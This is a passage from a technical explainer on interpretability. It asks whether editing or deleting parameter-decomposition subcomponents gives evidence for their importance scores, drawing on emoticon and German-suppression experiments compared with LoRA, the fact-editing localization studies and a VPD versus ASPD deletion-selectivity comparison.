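Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that adds a small trained matrix to an existing one. They trained LoRAs on the same weight matrix to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while leaving other predictions unchanged. They then measured side effects as KL divergence from the original model, both within 20 tokens of an emoticon and on all tokens where the subcomponent was unimportant.

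LoRAs trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the edit did near emoticons, but not across general text. LoRAs trained on 947 examples beat the edit on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that dealt only with emoticons. They conclude that such edits may be useful when labelled examples are scarce or when someone needs to understand the edit.

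Bushnaq and colleagues used the chosen subcomponent's scores to select the LoRA training examples, and measured success only on tokens where the subcomponent was active, so the comparison does not test whether it recognises every emoticon. The scores also helped the LoRAs, which would otherwise have needed another source of labelled emoticons.

### Fine-tuning a single number

A 2026 hackathon project at Goodfire fine-tuned only the multipliers of a model's subcomponents. This can strengthen, weaken or reverse what a subcomponent does, but cannot give it a new function. The researcher used VPD's existing decomposition and tried to destroy the model's ability to predict German but keep its ability to predict English.

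The first attempt trained the multipliers of 16 subcomponents associated with German. With very little German text, this damaged English less than LoRA did, but as the amount of text grew, LoRA matched it and then did better. Both methods tended to damage French, Spanish and Italian, because the researcher had mistakenly included only English in the text on which the model's behaviour was to be preserved.

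The subcomponents' labels suggested a reason, since 13 of the 16 described foreign or non-English text in general and only one, a value subcomponent in layer 3, mentioned German alone. The researcher then trained only that subcomponent's multiplier. The table shows how much German text each method needed to reduce German predictions to the level of random guessing while raising English cross-entropy by no more than about 0.1.

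| Method | Numbers trained | German tokens needed | Other languages damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent's multiplier | 1 | about 4 | Italian |
| Rank-one LoRA on the same matrix | about 1,500 | more than 4, fewer than 32 | French, Spanish, Italian |
| Rank-one LoRAs on all 24 matrices | about 55,000 | 32 | French, Spanish, Italian |

The single-matrix control shows that choosing the right matrix is not enough to protect French and Spanish, so the advantage comes from the particular subcomponent. The damage to Italian led the researcher to the labelling error mentioned earlier. Scores on Italian text could have given a warning before the edit.

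The four-token figure makes the method look more efficient than it is, as the researcher acknowledges. VPD had already processed a large amount of German during the decomposition, and someone had to identify the German subcomponent from its examples. The project also did not compare the edit with one based on a sparse autoencoder, so it is unclear how much of the benefit is specific to parameter decomposition.

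### What a successful edit shows about a score

A successful edit shows that changing part of a model can change a behaviour, but not necessarily that the model normally computes the behaviour there. The same problem arose in earlier work on editing facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues asked whether edits work best in the layers where a fact appears to be stored. They note that ROME, a method for rewriting facts, had an average success score of 99% in layer 6 of the language model GPT-J, and above 96% in every other layer except the last. Because these scores are so similar, a successful edit in one layer is weak evidence that the fact is stored there.

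Christensen and Smith found something similar for the Kobe Bryant sentence. They could zero out the whole MLP layer where an edit would be most effective, and concluded that the fact was not stored there.

The problem is worse when researchers optimise the edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a model with 1,024 attention heads and chose the 16 whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads did much less. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each set, random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these single-head edits matched the effect of fine-tuning across all the heads.

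An edit is therefore better evidence about a subcomponent when it can add less new behaviour. Deleting a subcomponent adds nothing, and changing its multiplier adds very little. The emoticon edit gave the subcomponent a new output, so its success shows that the read vector picks out emoticons, but doesn't show what the subcomponent did before the edit.

Rewriting a subcomponent also does not test its score directly, because the side effects of a new write vector depend on where the inner activation is large, which is not always where the score is high. For example, part B of the small matrix can have a score of 0 on the input (3, 1) although its inner activation is 2. Changing B's write vector from (1, 0) to (0, 5) changes the matrix's output from (10, 4) to (8, 14). Anything that depends on the second entry may now change, even though B was unimportant before the edit.

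The German edit also goes beyond the scores because its more successful solution made the multiplier negative, and a score covers only multipliers between 0 and 1. The small effect on English is consistent with low scores on English text, but a score of 0 would not have guaranteed it.

Deleting subcomponents is closer to what the scores describe, but VPD did poorly in an outside test of deletion. Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of one matrix in each of three models. They picked features from the autoencoder, deleted the subcomponents with the largest estimated effect on each feature, and measured how much the chosen features changed compared with the others. Dividing this by the result for randomly chosen subcomponents gives a ratio that is above 1 when the edit is more selective than a random one.

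| Model | VPD, one feature | VPD, several features | ASPD, one feature | ASPD, several features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 11.1 |

VPD's edits were no more selective than random ones, and on Gemma they were clearly less so. This is a serious result for anyone hoping to edit larger models with VPD, but it is less informative about the importance scores, because Cao and colleagues chose subcomponents by their effect on features, not by their importance. They also measured changes at the matrix's own output, some of which later layers might discard. VPD also seems to have separated the Gemma subcomponents badly. For an average pair, both subcomponents were active on 44% of the tokens on which either was active, compared with 3% for ASPD.

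A more direct test of the scores would be to delete one subcomponent from the weights and compare the change in the model's output at each token with what the scores predict. At tokens where the subcomponent's score is 0, the output should stay almost the same. A high score does not always predict a large change, because other parts of the model can compensate for the deletion (self-repair). Researchers would also need to delete other subcomponents of similar size and frequency from the same matrix, to check that the effect is specific to the chosen one. Even a good result would cover only one combination of ablations.
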